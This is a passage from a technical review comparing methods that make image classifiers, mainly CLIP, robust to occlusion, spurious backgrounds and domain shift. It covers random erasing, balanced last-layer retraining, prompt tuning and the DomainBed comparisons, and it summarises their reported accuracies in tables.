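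In *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019), Fong and Vedaldi described much the same failure that Chen and colleagues described six years later. They suggested that a network may learn a cat's face and neglect its body because photographers usually keep the whole animal in view. They divided ImageNet photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and dropped cells at random. Each photograph appeared twice in its batch, once whole and once with cells missing. Dropping an average of half the cells raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.4% to 77.0%. Showing each photograph only once, sometimes whole and sometimes partly covered, mostly gave worse results than ordinary training.

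Fong and Vedaldi tested only on whole images, so their gain of 0.6 points does not measure how well the network recognises a cat from its body. Neither method targets particular parts. Random erasing never completely hides a body that fills more than 40% of the picture.

These experiments used convolutional networks trained on labels. CLIP's image encoders are usually transformers, which cope better with occlusion, but *OASIC* (2026) calls this robustness largely incidental and notes that it weakens under strong or structured occlusion. *The JEPA Predictor* (2026) combines training on masked images with a network that fills in the features of hidden patches. The paper trained one linear probe on images with 25%, 56% or 77% of the content hidden. The method helped most under heavy masking and lowered accuracy only on dog breeds with 25% hidden, presumably because the filled-in features were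 less reliable than the many details still visible.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

About 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set appear on water. If the training set had equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, the background would no longer help predict the class. Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2023, uses such a balanced set to retrain only the last layer of a network. Retraining one layer requires little data, which matters here because the rarest combination has only 56 images, so a balanced sample of the training set can have at most 224.

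*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to CLIP and proposed contrastive feature recalibration (CFR), which doesn't need group labels for the training images. CFR collects the training images that a lightly trained CLIP misclassifies, then moves their features towards the centre of the correct class and away from the other classes. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for a CLIP vision transformer.

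| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair colour) | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | MetaShift (varied contexts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 57.9% | 23.3% | 14.1% | 89.2% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 89.7% | 85.6% | 68.1% | 92.3% |
| CFR, no group labels in training | 88.2% | 84.8% | 64.1% | 93.7% |

Retraining one layer can't add anything to what the frozen layers encode, so CLIP must already have represented the birds well enough to tell them apart. Average accuracy on Waterbirds hardly changed. With a convolutional CLIP model, however, balanced retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 45.6% to 73.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.1% to 83.8%.

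Balanced retraining breaks the association between background and class, which is much of what backdoor adjustment is meant to do, but it requires background labels. CFR mostly avoids this requirement, although You et al. still used group labels to track worst-group accuracy on validation images.

For occlusion, the groups would be something like "dog with hidden head" and "dog with hidden body", but none of the four datasets has them. Retraining could give the body more weight in the decision, but only if the encoder already represents the body.

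### Teaching CLIP to ignore a region

*Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adapts CLIP separately to each test image. The paper refers to "causal" features, but its method uses no causal graph or adjustment formula.

1. Take a part of the image that should not decide the answer, such as the background. A segmentation model can find it.
2. Ask CLIP to classify that part alone.
3. Adjust the vectors that stand for "a photo of a" in the class descriptions until CLIP gives every class about the same probability for that part.
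4. Classify the whole image with the adjusted descriptions.

For K classes, the loss in step 3 is

Σ_c P(c | part) · log(K · P(c | part))

If an empty beach gets 90% for "crab" and 10% for "spider", the loss is 0.37. At 50% each, it is zero. Ma and colleagues report these accuracies on the worst group for CLIP ViT-B/32:

| Task | Zero-shot | Background masked | Spurious Feature Eraser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
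| Spider or crab | 42.0% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| Camel or deer | 66.4% | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Waterbird or landbird | 40.0% | 51.5% | 65.3% |

The 42% is for spiders on beaches. These pictures came from image generators, and Ma and colleagues designed the scenes to mislead CLIP, so the figure doesn't show how often CLIP mislabels spiders in real photos. Most of the gain on spiders comes from knowing where the animal is, since masking the background alone recovers 48 of the 53 points. On Waterbirds, prompt tuning contributes more than half of the gain.

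When nobody has marked the background, the method can use the four corners of the image together with similar pictures of unrelated classes. On difficult classes from three sets of ordinary images, this raised average accuracy from 25.8% to 40.5%. Patches from random positions also helped, even though some of them must have shown part of the object. Ma and colleagues suggest that the tuning stops CLIP from classifying images from partial information.

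That could be a disadvantage under occlusion. If a hedge hides everything but a dog's head, the model has only partial information, and if it has learned to treat the patch showing the head as inconclusive, it may miss the dog. Ma and colleagues did not test this.

Other methods give CLIP the object's outline instead. *LAS-CLIP* (2026) does this with a small adapter and loses less accuracy than AlphaCLIP when the outline is too large or in the wrong place.

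### Choosing a description for each image

SAGE (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs no training, group labels or outlines. It compares each image with the classes under 80 phrasings, such as "a photo of a landbird", and keeps the phrasing with the largest gap between the highest and lowest class scores.

Suppose an image shows a waterbird on land. One phrasing gives cosines of 0.25 for "landbird" and 0.24 for "waterbird", and another gives 0.23 and 0.26. SAGE correctly picks the second. But if a third phrasing gave 0.28 and 0.23, SAGE would pick that one and be wrong, because it favors confident answers whether or not they are correct.

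Ye and colleagues argue that a misleading background brings the class scores closer together. Their proof suggests the opposite, because it assumes that the right class then gets almost no probability, which would make the gap between the scores large. Their experiments are more persuasive, since phrasings with larger gaps tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA in all five models they tested.

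| Worst group, average of five models | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard zero-shot | 36.7% | 75.3% |
| All 80 phrasings averaged | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| One phrasing at random | 40.1% | 74.9% |
| SAGE | 44.9% | 80.6% |

On Waterbirds, choosing a phrasing at random gives 3.4 of the 8.2 points gained, so the selection rule accounts for the other 4.8. SAGE takes little compute and helps somewhat, but accuracy on the worst group is still below 50%.

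The choice of model may matter more. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models and found that the size and quality of the training data predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently than model size did.

### What happened when every method got equal tuning

By 2020, researchers had published many methods for learning features that stay reliable across sources of data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that inconsistent experiments made these methods hard to compare. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed, which runs every method on the same seven datasets with the same network, usually a ResNet-50. They tried 20 random settings of each method for each test source and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

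Plain training, which minimises the average error on the training images, averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best of the eight alternatives reached 67.2%. IRM, the causally motivated method from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, averaged 66.0%. It is designed to find features on which the same classifier is best in every training source.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also varied how they chose each method's settings. This matters because, in normal use, there are no labelled images from the test source to choose them with. The table compares plain training with IRM on the wildlife photographs and on digits whose colour was deliberately made misleading.

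| Settings chosen using | Wildlife, plain | Wildlife, IRM | Coloured digits, plain | Coloured digits, IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out images from the training sources | 47.2% | 47.9% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training source left out at a time | 46.2% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test source | 52.7% | 50.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

In the wildlife results, where backgrounds change, the causally motivated method IRM has no consistent advantage over plain training. Its one clear success is on coloured digits, where it gains almost 12 points if the settings are chosen using test data. So IRM can remove a strong false cue, but the researchers could not find the settings needed to do this from the training sources alone.

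Plain training got some help from random crops, colour changes and other image alterations, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used for every method on all but the digit datasets. They describe such alterations as a way of removing features. They also note that their results don't rule out larger gains from better tuning.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a possible reason for the disappointing results. Penalizing features that vary between sources can raise ordinary training error, which may cancel the benefit. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) did better than causality-based methods under DomainBed's protocol by making the whole distribution of losses similar across sources.

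### Does the lesson hold for CLIP?

DomainBed's first networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so fine-tuning could erase less useful knowledge from them than it can from CLIP. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, using an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on five of the datasets. They also separated out the images that the model had matched poorly with their correct labels before fine-tuning.

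| Method | Average of five datasets | Wildlife cameras | Poorly matched images, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 71.5% | 33.2% | 48.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.5% | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| CORAL (similar feature statistics in every source) | 65.0% | 39.6% | 45.8% |
| Averaging weights during training | 73.6% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the test source as well | 86.8% | 92.4% | 75.8% |

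CORAL, which was designed for invariance, again did about as well as plain training, but plain training now fell below the model's zero-shot accuracy. Most of the methods that did well kept the model close to its pre-trained state or averaged its weights, and CLIPood does both. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly use what the model learned in pre-training. They used each method's recommended settings instead of tuning all methods equally, so small differences between the methods mean little.

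Other studies report different baseline accuracies. In *Attention Head Purification* (2024), full fine-tuning of CLIP averaged 69.7% and also fell below zero-shot accuracy, while LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, reached 75.6%. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports 74.3% for plain training, four points above zero-shot. *SHED* (2026) beats its own plain fine-tuning baseline by 2.7 points on average. That gain is smaller than the differences between these studies' baselines, some of which arise because the studies used different pre-trained models.

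Pre-training doesn't remove the underlying problem. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP only on natural images or only on renditions such as drawings, and found that it generalised about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet.

### How the remedies compare

Song and colleagues measured CLIP-ICM's lead over CLIPood on the wildlife photographs in their own tests. A comparison that tunes both methods equally, as DomainBed does, would show whether that lead is reliable.

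Comparing results from different papers is not a reliable way to compare remedies, because the papers report very different baselines. On the worst Waterbirds group, Ye and colleagues measured 27.6% accuracy for zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14, Ma and colleagues measured 32.9%, and Rubinstein and colleagues measured 83.6%. That 56-point spread is larger than any gain reported for CLIP on this dataset.

There is no such comparison for hidden parts. Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Song and colleagues did not test their causal methods against random erasing on partly hidden objects. Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy under occlusion, but they did not use CLIP or record which part of the object was covered.

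| Remedy | What must be known in advance | Cost | Shifts tested | Hidden parts tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random erasing | Class labels | Almost none | Covered rectangles | Yes, but not part by part, and not with CLIP |
| Whole and covered copies in each batch | Class labels | Twice as many images per training step | None (ordinary ImageNet images) | No |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | Class and group of each image | One layer of training | Backgrounds and other group differences | No |
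| CFR | Class labels, plus groups for validation | Light training | Same as above | No |
| Spurious Feature Eraser | Regions to ignore, or a guess at them | Tuning for every test image | Backgrounds, difficult classes | No |
| SAGE | A list of phrasings | Very low | Backgrounds, gender, image style and source | No |
| Averaging weights during training | Class labels | Low, one model at test time | Image style and source, camera sites | No |
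| Averaging three pre-trained models (causal) | Class labels and frequencies | Three rounds of fine-tuning, three models at test time | Unequal class sizes | Four images of one class |
| CDC (causal) | Class labels | Several prompts to train and combine | New classes, other datasets | No |
| CLIP-ICM (causal) | Which alterations preserve the class | Altered images or captions, one projection | Image style and source, camera sites | No |
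| Swapping backgrounds in the embedding (causal) | A supply of other scenes | Almost none | Backgrounds | No |
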